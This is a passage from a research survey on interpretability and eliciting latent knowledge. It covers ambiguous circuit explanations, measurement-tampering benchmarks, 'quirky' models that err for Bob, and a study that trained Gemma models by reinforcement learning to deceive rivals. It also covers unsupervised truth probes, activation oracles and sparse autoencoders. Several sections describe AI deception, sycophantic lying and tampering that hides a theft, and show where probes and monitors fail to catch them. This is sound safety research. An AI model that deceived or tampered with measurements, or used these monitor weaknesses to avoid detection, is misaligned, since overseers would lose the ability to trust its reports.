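In these experiments, the count rose with width because a wider network has more places where a calculation could happen. The result could have been different if the wider networks had used only a few neurons and left the rest inactive. With one output, a network of width 2 has 10 connections and one of width 5 has 40, so the number of possible sets of connections rises from about a thousand to about a trillion. Most of these sets don't compute the right function, but even if only a tiny fraction do, the count still grows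 enormously.

In these experiments, a larger network increases the number of mappings that pass the same tests. This effect differs from the one in the argument about penalties, where a larger predictor could cause the correct mapping to be penalized more than a wrong one.

Training the network on more tasks had the opposite effect. Méloux and colleagues kept the width at 3 and trained networks to compute between one and six different gates from the same two inputs. The number of explanations per gate fell significantly up to four gates, and adding more made no significant difference. They had expected a fall because a network with several tasks has to use its neurons more efficiently. Six hidden neurons computing four outputs presumably have less room for duplicates.

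A large predictor has far more neurons than these networks and far more to predict. The experiments varied width and the number of tasks separately, so they don't show which effect would be larger if both increased. The tasks were also closely related, since every gate was a function of the same two inputs.

More careful training didn't remove the ambiguity. When Méloux and colleagues trained the networks to a much lower error, slightly fewer algorithms fitted, but each still had about as many mappings. Adding random noise to the inputs during training reduced the average number of circuits from 52 to 29, but each circuit then had more interpretations, and the average total number of interpretations rose from 107,000 to 285,000. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a gate had several explanations, so the ambiguity can't come only from training.

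The researchers also tried a more realistic task, training a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s in the MNIST collection of digit images. The network had two hidden layers of 128 neurons, followed by three layers of three neurons and a single output. They couldn't search the whole network, so they cut it at the first three-neuron layer and searched the last part, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the first part can continue into any of these, so the full network has either no valid circuits or at least 3,209. This shows that harder data don't remove the ambiguity, but it is weaker evidence about larger networks, because the part they searched was as small as the XOR networks.

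### Any algorithm in any network

Méloux and colleagues assigned variables to single neurons or groups of neurons, but networks often spread one piece of information across many neurons that also carry other information. Researchers therefore usually allow mappings that convert a layer's activations to new coordinates and assign variables to those coordinates. To swap a variable, they convert the activations, replace the values of that variable's coordinates, and convert back, so the conversion must be reversible. The conversion is essentially a rotation in a linear mapping and can be much more complicated in a non-linear one.

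Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit on this conversion, the test tells us almost nothing. For any algorithm and any network, some mapping gives a perfect IIA if five assumptions hold:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
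- The network has enough neurons and layers to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

These assumptions are fairly weak. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, satisfy the second with probability 1 before training, if we ignore rounding. They acknowledge that the second and third can fail in some networks.

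The proof turns the conversion into a lookup table. No two inputs share the same activations, so the table can assign each input a code in which every coordinate identifies the input on its own. We can then read any variable from any coordinate. Swapping a coordinate between two inputs creates a mixed code that no real input has. We can map this code back to any unused activations, so we choose some that make the network produce the output the algorithm predicts. Suitable activations never run out, because they form a continuum while the mixed codes can be listed one by one.

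In the XOR example, the mixed code takes "both on" from the source and everything else from the base. The table converts it into activations that make the network output "false". The network passes only because whoever built the table had already used the algorithm to work out the answer. The theorem resembles Putnam's argument that an interpretation can make almost any theory true, although here the interpretation must also match the effects of interventions.

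For the SmartVault, the swap involving a fake camera feed would therefore no longer show which variable the predictor uses. Different unrestricted mappings would confirm different answers, one a variable for whether the diamond is there and another a variable for whether a diamond appears on the screen.

The theorem shows only that such mappings exist. To see whether training could find them, Sutter and colleagues first used a task in which a network sees two pairs of short lists of numbers. The network should answer yes if the lists match in both pairs or in neither, and no if they match in only one. The researchers tested an algorithm that checks each pair and then compares the two results.

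Linear mappings scored much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which suggested that the results of the two checks were easier to find early in the network. Non-linear mappings scored almost perfectly in every layer, so this pattern disappeared. The most complex mappings scored above 80 per cent even on untrained networks. But an algorithm that copies the first list before comparing anything scored only about 50 per cent with every kind of mapping. The researchers suspect that their non-linear mappings weren't powerful enough for this algorithm.

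They then used models with 31 million to 410 million parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. The models had to complete text such as "Ann and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave the bag to" with "Ann". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named.

Complex mappings matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained models of all four sizes. These models can't do the task, so the result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network performs the task correctly. The algorithm also matched, less accurately, the trained 31-million and 70-million versions, which never learned the task.

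The 410-million-parameter version began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A non-linear mapping with eight layers scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Mappings with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training. Linear mappings came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's performance on the task.

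Training therefore seems to put the information a task requires into a form that a simpler mapping can use. This is encouraging for ontology identification because it suggests that the correct mapping might become simpler as a model improves. However, the variable in this experiment helps the model choose the right word. The experiment doesn't show that training would do the same for a diamond's location when that location doesn't affect the forecast.

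### Which limits on a mapping are justified?

Sutter and colleagues describe their result as a dilemma. Allowing only linear mappings avoids the theorem but assumes that networks store concepts linearly, which may be false. Allowing non-linear mappings means deciding how much complexity to accept in return for a higher score, and nobody has a principled way to do that. Researchers had already debated a similar problem with probes, the small models that read a concept from a network's activations, because a powerful probe can learn the task itself. They proposed several ways to measure or limit a probe's complexity but never agreed on one.

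In one experiment, linear mappings did identify the right algorithm. Sutter and colleagues trained one set of networks to use the formula "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" and another to use "Q and (P or R)", which always has the same value. They then tested both formulas on each set. With linear mappings, the correct formula scored perfectly in both sets, while the other formula scored about 0.75 in the first set and about 0.65 in the second. With non-linear mappings, both formulas scored nearly perfectly in both sets.

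This is good evidence that unrestricted mappings hide a real difference. It is weaker evidence for restricting the mappings to linear ones, because the researchers had trained each network to keep the formula's variables in particular neurons, where a linear mapping could find them. The formal theory gives no reason to prefer linear mappings either. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that an abstraction of one model carries over to any reversible recoding of that model, linear or not.

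Another way to restrict mappings is to require them to work on new inputs. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the mappings' training data. When Sutter and colleagues tested the mappings on entirely different names, complex mappings failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model but still scored perfectly on the trained one. Linear mappings did fairly well on the trained model. The complex mappings' earlier success on the untrained model had apparently depended on having seen the names before.

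Testing on new names therefore helps expose mappings that work like lookup tables, but it doesn't necessarily distinguish between two algorithms in a trained network. In the experiment with the two formulas, the test examples were also new, and non-linear mappings still gave both formulas nearly perfect scores.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept the theorem in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, a general account of what it takes for a system to carry out a computation. They are willing to say that a system implements an algorithm whenever some mapping works, however strange. But they argue that an implementation is a good explanation only if it helps us predict what the system will do in new situations.

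For example, suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match in the same way that two faces do. If the child does this by comparing the two pairs, we should expect the child to succeed with arrows too, once the child can tell up from down. An explanation that relies on a contrived mapping for shapes and faces gives us no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues would therefore choose limits on mappings by how well the resulting explanations predict, and they expect the right limits to vary between systems and tasks.

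They see some justification for the linear limit, since later parts of a network can easily use linearly stored information. They also mention small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way, but they knew of no such case for a causal variable in a pretrained large language model.

This seems a better answer than fixing one level of complexity for every network, but it is hard to apply to the SmartVault. Researchers can invent new names easily because they know what the algorithm should do with each one. To test a variable for the diamond's location, they need to know where the diamond is in the source case. They can find this out for plans they understand, but they most need to test the plans they can't follow.

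Another example from Geiger and colleagues shows that explaining a network and translating its states can require different things. A circuit could first check whether the two shapes match and then compute the final answer directly from all four objects. No part of it stores whether the two faces match, but we can work this out from the shape result and the final answer. If the final answer is "yes", the faces match exactly when the shapes do, and if it is "no", they match exactly when the shapes don't.

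A reporter that combined the two results would always answer correctly about the faces. This is true even if one denies that the circuit represents anything about them, on the grounds that changing that fact alone would mean rewiring the circuit. A correct translation therefore doesn't require the network to use the human concept as a step in its own computation.

### Whether the explanation has to be unique

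Méloux and colleagues suggest that having several explanations of a network may be enough for practical purposes, as long as each one predicts the network's behaviour and allows people to control it. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but make the same predictions. They doubt that people who want a single explanation could settle on one by choosing the simplest, because it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different explanation for using one more neuron.

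*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) goes further and argues that interpretations can't be unique, because they depend on how much detail we include. A complete description of a circuit is always a valid interpretation, though not a useful one. The paper develops a way to judge whether two interpretations are equivalent instead of looking for a single correct one.

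For a reporter, it doesn't matter if two mappings for "the diamond is in the room" use different neurons or even assume different algorithms, as long as they also agree in cases where a theft is hidden.

### From toy networks to language models

Researchers can't test every circuit in a large language model, but they can extract several for the same task and compare them. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this with five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers varied how common the words were and extracted 75 circuits automatically.

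The circuits contained different connections, as the toy experiments would suggest, but they seemed to do the same thing. Connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of connections shared by most of the word-frequency groups achieved at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal states between rare and common words also worked.

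Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that the differences come from the extraction method, which removes connections one at a time. If either of two connections is sufficient, a small difference in the data can determine which one the method keeps. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to switch between copying from the prompt and answering from memory. Six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected this. The tests could still have missed small differences in the Pythia models, or differences at a finer level than connections between components.

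Not all rival circuits are interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also found that its different circuits for the same behaviour didn't work alike. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits extracted from different versions of one task sometimes shared few connections and worked poorly on each other's examples. This may be because a model handles some examples of a task differently from others. We therefore can't tell from structure alone whether two circuits are real rivals, and have to test each one on the other's inputs.

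Stability might also help researchers choose among circuits. *Certified Circuits* (2026) points out that replacing the examples used to find a circuit with equivalent ones can change the result substantially, and offers a method with guarantees against this. A stable circuit is less likely to be an artifact of the particular examples used. But a circuit that tracks what people would believe could be just as stable as one that tracks the truth, if the examples include only cases people can judge.

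*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) comes closest to an exhaustive count in real models. It takes a small group of neurons that seems responsible for a language model's answer to a question and tests every subset of the group. Other subsets often work equally well when the model's confidence is low, but less often when it is high. The results depend heavily on how researchers disable a neuron. Setting its activation to zero led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons than replacing the activation with a value from another input.

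## Experiments with planted knowledge: which answer does training find?

The small-network experiments had no equivalent of a hidden theft. Researchers can create one by training a language model to represent a fact that its output or its evaluator gets wrong. They then train a probe on cases where the true and misleading answers agree, and test it on cases where they differ. A probe that gives the true answer in the test cases has behaved like the direct translator, and one that gives the misleading answer has behaved like the human simulator.

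### A diamond in a Python program

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) turned the SmartVault into short Python programs. Each program starts with a list that contains a diamond. A protector and a robber then take several actions, and the program prints three measurements: the greatest shine of any object in the vault, the greatest hardness, and a description of the contents. In one example, the protector rewrites the functions that report shine and contents, and the robber then takes the diamond but leaves a rock that is just as hard. All three measurements look normal, although the diamond is gone.

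A language model learned to predict the measurements from the program. In 5,000 trusted programs, the measurements never looked normal if the diamond was missing. Another 20,000 programs also used more complicated actions. In 8,000 of these, the diamond was safe and all the measurements looked normal. In 2,000, the diamond was gone but the measurements still looked normal. The detection methods could use the measurements from every program but had no labels showing where the measurements were wrong.

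Roger and colleagues scored each method by its AUROC, here the chance that the method scores a randomly chosen real diamond higher than a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0.

One of the better methods exploits clumsy tampering. If the three measurements disagree, something has probably interfered with at least one of them. Researchers can therefore train a probe to distinguish these programs from trusted ones, then look for the same signs in programs where all three measurements look normal. This gives them examples of tampering that nobody had to label. The other three datasets worked in a similar way:

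| Dataset | Hidden fact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Python vault | Is the diamond still there? | Four methods clearly beat the simple ones |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | Did it really make the profit? | The tampering probe did best but was far from perfect |
| Texts rewritten according to rules | Did the last rule apply? | The tampering probe beat the simple methods but fell well short of a probe trained on the truth |
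| Short functions with tests | Is a function that passes its tests correct? | No method beat the simple ones |

For the vault, Roger and colleagues say in one place that the four methods almost match a probe trained on the truth, and in another that they don't come close. On the stories, some probes trained only on trusted cases scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rank fake profits above real ones.

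The last two datasets contain no cases where a failed attempt at tampering leaves strong evidence behind, which may be why the methods did worse there. Relying on such evidence is a serious limitation for the SmartVault, because a sufficiently competent thief might never leave any. The language model also predicted the short functions' test results poorly, so it may not have represented whether the functions were correct. None of the tampering had been trained to avoid detection.

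### Models that make mistakes for Bob

In the other founding study, the model itself gives the wrong answers. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions to make 96 "quirky" models. These models answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and make a systematic mistake when it contains the name Bob. In addition problems with Bob in the prompt, for example, the model accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it accepts 34 + 25 = 69 and rejects 34 + 25 = 59.

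The main test trained probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions in each set, then tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. An addition question counted as easy if the smaller of its two numbers was small. On Alice's questions, the model's upcoming answer is also the correct one, so the training labels fit both a probe for the correct answer and a probe for the model's answer.

Mallen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between Bob's answers and the truth each probe recovered:

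recovered share = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe trained on Bob's answers to Bob's questions set the floor at 0.53, and one trained on true answers to Alice's questions set the ceiling at 0.87. The best method scored 0.79, about three quarters of the way from the floor to the ceiling. When the test didn't also require a move from easy to hard questions, the best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap.

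Probes on the middle layers usually gave the true answer to Bob's questions, but probes on later layers sometimes gave Bob's answer. Both could do well on Alice's questions, so ordinary validation wouldn't reveal the difference. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer whose margin above chance, on questions like the training ones, was at least 95 per cent of the best layer's. If chance is 0.50 and the best layer scores 0.90, the rule selects the earliest layer that scores at least 0.88. The rule requires no labels for Bob's questions, but they proposed it after seeing that middle layers generalized better, so it isn't an independent prediction.

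Mallen and colleagues also tried a simple form of anomaly detection. They recorded the outputs of the probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the outputs were on new questions. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. The detector did worse on three datasets where the model hadn't really learned to answer differently for Bob, which suggests it was partly detecting a change in how the model produced its answers, not just an unfamiliar name.

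The recovered share rose with the capability of the base model, the opposite of what the argument from size suggests. However, the largest model had only 12 billion parameters, and people already have words for the facts involved. A model trained on human text had probably learned to represent correct sums before anyone taught it Bob's mistakes. These results show that a probe can find a concept the model shares with people, but not that it could translate an unfamiliar ontology. Nearly every experiment with planted knowledge has this limit, since researchers can only plant and score facts they can state.

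### Labels that agree in every training case

The tie between the truth and the model's own answer can also break the other way. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied a game in which the prompt tells a model a secret bit, t, which is 0 or 1. The model should report t to an ally and the opposite to a rival. Let a be the answer the game prescribes:

With an ally, a = t

With a rival, a = 1 − t

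A probe trained only on conversations with allies gets the same labels whether researchers mean it to detect t or a. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. In conversations with rivals, a and t are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for detecting a is one minus its AUROC for detecting t.

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train three copies of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 until they deceived rivals every time. At the last layer, probes trained only on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth when tested on rivals, so they ranked almost every pair of rival cases backwards. The activations still encoded the secret bit, since probes trained on both allies and rivals, with true labels, scored 1.000 on them.

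This second kind of probe had about twice as many examples, including some correctly labelled deceptions. The equivalent in the SmartVault would be hidden thefts labelled as thefts, which developers don't have. Training only on allies did work at some earlier layers, which fits the pattern in the quirky models.

Another comparison closely resembles the thought experiment about two reporters. Using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with unchanged weights, Jayabahu compared two probes trained under different system prompts. Both answered every held-out ally case correctly under the first prompt, so this validation could not distinguish them. But on the same rival cases, one scored 0.080 for the truth and the other 0.986.

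The prompt includes the secret bit, so the successful probes may have just read a stored copy of it. When the model had to work out the bit itself, none of the versions Jayabahu tested deceived reliably.

### Searching for truth without labels

If human labels can't distinguish the truth from what people believe, one might try to do without them. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction in a model's activations that behaves as truth should. For each yes-or-no question q, the researchers give the model two texts, x⁺ with the answer "Yes" and x⁻ with the answer "No". They subtract the average activation for each kind of text so that the probe can't just detect which answer the text ends with. The probe then gives each text a probability p of being true.

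These probabilities should satisfy two conditions. A statement and its negation should have probabilities that add up to 1, and one of the two should be clearly false. The loss for each question penalizes departures from both:

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The second term gives a loss of 0.25 to a probe that assigns every text a probability of 0.5, which would otherwise have zero loss. The answer to a question counts as "Yes" if the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) is above 0.5. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means true, so the researchers reported whichever choice was more accurate.

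Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the method answered 71.2 per cent of questions correctly. Asking the models directly gave 67.2 per cent after a correction for their bias towards particular answers, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7 per cent. In one model, putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt reduced the accuracy of direct answers from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but the method stayed above 80 per cent. The unusual format may have caused the drop, since Burns and colleagues noted that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the result may not show that the model kept its knowledge despite a misleading prompt.

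They expected few features other than truth to satisfy the two conditions. In fact any yes-or-no feature can, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. Suppose the questions ask whether the diamond is in the vault, and let h be 1 if a person watching the video would believe that it is and 0 otherwise. Define a probe by p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Then:

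First term: [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

Second term: min{h, 1 − h}² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0

Answer: ½ × [h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h

This probe always answers as the viewer would, and its loss is zero, the lowest possible. In a hidden theft, it gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0. A probe for the truth gives the opposite probabilities and has the same loss. The calculation doesn't depend on what h means, so the result would be the same if h were whether the video was recorded on a Tuesday.

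A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. For any probe and any set of questions, replacing the probe's output p with 1 − p for both texts of each question reverses its answers to those questions. The loss stays exactly the same, once a small asymmetry in the original loss is corrected. For every possible set of answers, there is therefore a probe with the same loss as the original.

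These theorems don't show that a linear probe could compute every such feature, or that training would find it. To see what training does find, Farquhar and colleagues added an irrelevant word to the end of each film review, "Banana" for half of them and "Shed" for the rest. Contrast-consistent search and two simpler unsupervised methods then did no better than chance at judging whether a review was positive. Many of the probes from contrast-consistent search identified the added word perfectly instead.

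In a more realistic version, each review came with a random opinion from a character called Alice, and the methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. Predicting Alice's opinion resembles what a human simulator does, although the probe may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the proposed answer. In another experiment, Alice's example answers were wrong whenever a text was about a company. Contrast-consistent search then produced probes that differed only in their random starting points. For new texts about companies, almost half of these probes gave Alice's wrong answer and the rest gave the right one.

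Burns had suggested that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, which people could check one by one. Farquhar and colleagues doubted this, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet. If they are right, more capable models could contain more features that might be mistaken for the truth, even if they also represent the truth more clearly.

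*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups similar pairs of texts and normalizes each group separately, which can remove a prominent distraction such as an added word. But the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge either.

On the quirky models, contrast-consistent search also did worse with more data. It recovered 54 per cent of the gap when it used only Alice's easy questions, but 15 per cent when it used all the questions, including Bob's. The method's main advantage was supposed to be that it could learn from unlabelled hard cases.

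### From easy questions to hard ones

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested unsupervised methods and probes trained on easy questions. Their easy training set contained statements about which of two numbers is larger, and the harder task was to judge solutions to school mathematics problems. Each problem had one right and one wrong solution. The researchers chose one at random and gave it extra punctuation, a different tense or a character who agreed with it. The more prominent the added feature was to the model, the more the methods' accuracy fell.

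A separate test used statements by politicians. When the researchers asked which statements were true, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. The methods also had trouble when nearly all the training examples were of one kind, as when a monitor receives thousands of harmless computer commands and hardly any malicious ones. Questions with no factual answer, such as whether a political ideal is right, were a third difficulty. A good method should give these a middling score and give confident scores only to questions the model can answer.

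No method dealt reliably with any of the three problems. Canavan and colleagues also tried combining several unsupervised probes, hoping that at least one would find the truth, and mixing easy labelled questions with hard unlabelled ones. Both sometimes helped, but neither was reliable.

A probe trained on easy questions can also fail on harder ones even when the model represents the answers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple facts worked well on other simple facts but poorly on harder tasks, such as counting the cities in a list that belong to a given country. A probe trained directly on one of these harder tasks scored about 1.0, so the model did represent the answers, but along a different direction from the one found by training on simple facts.

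Results for different kinds of falsehood are similar. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on any of five types of true and false statement worked on the other four in a 70-billion-parameter model, but missed sycophantic lies, which agree with what the user wants to hear. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each, so a general direction existed, but training on fewer kinds had not found it. The other probes were also worse at detecting sycophantic lies after the developers had trained the model as a chatbot, so a probe that works on one version of a model may not work on the next.

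*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared eight earlier linear probes and found that they differed most in their training data. Some probes that their developers call deception detectors had in effect learned to detect lies.

### Describing the evaluator

Another way to get honest answers in cases nobody can check is to train the model's own answers. In an experiment in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, a model judged whether a user's one-digit addition was right. The model earned 1 point for correcting a wrong sum and s points for agreeing with it, where s varied between 0.5 and 1.5. The prompt described how easily the evaluator could be swayed, which corresponded to s. After training, the researchers described an evaluator who couldn't be swayed at all, a kind the model had never encountered.

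Without the descriptions, agreeing with a wrong sum and correcting it would earn the same average reward if s were spread evenly over its range. Honesty and flattery would then be tied, much like the two reporters. Models trained without descriptions agreed with wrong sums 47.9 per cent of the time, almost the same as before training. With descriptions, the average fell to 21.6 per cent, but three of the nine runs stayed sycophantic, although they differed from the others only in random seed.

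In the second experiment, researchers trained a model on politically slanted articles, each with a description of its slant, and then asked it for unbiased writing. An automated judge rated 64.8 per cent of the results as even-handed, compared with 49.8 per cent for a model trained without the descriptions. The original model had scored 82.0 per cent, so the method undid only part of the damage from the slanted articles. In both experiments, the researchers could easily describe what a better evaluator would want. It is less clear what description would make a model report a theft that no evaluator had detected.

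### Models that describe activations in words

Each probe answers one question, but the reporter in the SmartVault should answer any question. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) came closer to such a reporter by training language models, called oracles, to answer questions in ordinary English about another model's activations. They add these activations to the oracle's own at marked positions in its prompt, before the question. They trained the oracles on about a million examples to describe a model's instructions, answer yes-or-no questions about a text, and predict the words before or after it.

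The hardest test used models with a secret word, a design from *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). Each model gives hints about a word, such as "moon", but never states it, and the word appears in neither its training data nor its prompt. An oracle whose training had included no activations from models with secrets named the word in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that examined the model's internal states.

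Karvonen and colleagues also taught models facts about 100 invented people, such as their favourite foods, and gave the oracles activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. The oracles for open models answered about 14 per cent of questions correctly, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35 per cent. Some of the errors may come from the models rather than the oracles, because the open models could answer more than 80 per cent of open-ended questions about these people but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

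An oracle can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the text near an activation and infers its answer from it. This is almost exactly what a human simulator does. Secret words help rule out text inversion because the text doesn't contain them. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) raises a related problem, that a description may reflect what the describing model has learned about the world rather than what the model being described represents.

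In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to discourage text inversion by splitting a model's written reasoning in two and training the oracle to answer questions about the second part from activations in the first. This and other changes raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance, but the oracles still often invented details. In a test with secret words, single answers were right 46.6 per cent of the time. When the researchers accepted an answer only if at least eight of ten attempts agreed, 94.3 per cent of the accepted answers were right, but only 19.4 per cent of cases met that threshold. Requiring agreement helps filter out random guesses, but it would not filter out an oracle that consistently simulated a human observer.

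Oracles can also miss information present in their own activations. *When activation oracles learn not to read* reports that some fine-tuned oracles confidently failed to name a concept that a linear probe could still find there.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a system to describe activations in text without needing correct answers. The system learns from how well each activation can be reconstructed from its description. The description therefore seems to need real information about the activation, but a reader could still misunderstand that information.

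*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this by changing the initial guesses about a model's thoughts used to start training. Autoencoders that started from entirely implausible guesses did nearly as well as the normal ones at reconstruction, the training objective, yet 99.3 per cent of their statements were implausible. The text had apparently become a code that the system could read regardless of what the words meant in English. The initial guesses largely determined which descriptions people would see.

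## Observation of large models: do their concepts match each other and ours?

Researchers studying an ordinary trained model have to guess which concept to look for, whereas in the experiments with planted knowledge they already knew. Even a sensible guess can differ from the concept the model uses. Researchers now understand one small example of this well, which comes from a board game.

In Othello, black and white take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A player who traps a line of the opponent's discs flips them to their own colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from Othello games. The lists contained no picture of the board and no rules, but the network learned to predict legal moves almost without error.

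The researchers then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got about a fifth of the squares wrong, while non-linear probes got only 1.7 per cent wrong at the best layer, so the researchers concluded that the network represented the board non-linearly. When they edited the activations to change a probe's reading of a square, the network's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the edited board, so the network was using this information.

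In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same network with different labels. They trained linear probes to read whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). In the later layers, these probes classified more than 99 per cent of squares correctly. The new labels suit the network's task because the rules are the same for both players and the legal moves depend only on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is.

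If we know whose turn it is, we can convert either pair of labels into the other. For an occupied square, let c be 1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white. Let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is, and let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Then:

m = c × t

c = m × t

Suppose the network stores m and t, and a linear probe for colour computes a weighted sum of the two. The disc is black if m and t are both 1 or both −1. These two cases give opposite sums, which average to zero. The disc is white in the other two cases, whose sums also average to zero. If a cutoff separated the black discs from the white ones, the two averages would differ, so no cutoff works. A non-linear probe can multiply m by t, which probably explains why the first study needed one.

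A correct mapping to "black" therefore exists but takes two steps. Researchers who accepted only linear mappings would have concluded that the network had no clear representation of a disc's colour. A penalty on complexity would have handled this case better, since one multiplication adds very little complexity to a translator.

The same example also has a rival mapping. If all the labelled positions came from black's turns, a probe for "mine" would look like a perfect probe for "black". It would give the wrong colour for every occupied square on white's turns, much as the probes trained only on allies failed on rivals. In this case, adding labels from white's turns would solve the problem, because anyone can see the colour of a disc.

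### Features that change with the random seed

Nanda and colleagues still had to think of the right labels. Sparse autoencoders avoid this by learning a dictionary of features from the activations alone. If a network had one natural set of features, we might expect repeated runs of the method to find it.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In one test, on part of the open language model Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of about 131,000 features were shared between runs. Features also differed between runs in several layers of three language models. Autoencoders that penalize the total strength of the active features learned more consistent features across runs than TopK autoencoders, a newer kind that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features. Paulo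 and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations, rather than a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. A small dictionary might have one feature for "the diamond is there", while a larger one has separate features for "the diamond is there by day" and "the diamond is there at night". Researchers call this feature splitting.

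The penalty on strength can favor combining two concepts into one feature. Let a and b be perpendicular directions of length 1 in the space of activations, with a standing for the diamond and b for daylight. When the diamond is present in daylight, the activation is a + b. Separate features for a and b each need a strength of 1, for a total of 2. One combined feature in the direction (a + b)/√2 needs a strength of only √2, or about 1.41. Both versions reconstruct the activation exactly, but the combined feature has the lower penalty, even if the network computes the two facts separately. A large dictionary has room for many such combinations.

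Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, looked for a dictionary size that would give a complete set of basic features. When they moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, some added information the smaller dictionary had missed, while others only restated what it already contained. The smaller dictionaries were therefore incomplete. But the features of the larger ones weren't basic, because a second autoencoder could often break them down. For example, it split a feature for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

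This is good evidence against a unique list of features, but weaker evidence that human questions have rival answers. Someone with the larger dictionary can still tell whether the diamond is there by checking whether either the day or the night feature is active. Like the many mappings in small networks, two dictionaries can divide the same information differently and still support the same answer.

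The instability causes more trouble when people treat the features as a finished translation. Someone who searches one dictionary for a sign of tampering might miss a feature that appears in another run's dictionary. Squires and Ravikumar add that the same change to a concept, such as switching it off, can affect the network differently depending on which dictionary defines the concept.

### Which inputs do models treat as similar?

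Two networks can have similar activations even if autoencoders divide those activations differently. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, compared networks by asking which inputs each one places close together. For each input i, let A(i) be its k nearest neighbours in the first model and B(i) its k nearest neighbours in the second. The score is the average, over all inputs, of:

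(number of inputs in both A(i) and B(i)) / k

If two models agree on 3 of an image's 10 nearest neighbours, that image contributes 0.3.

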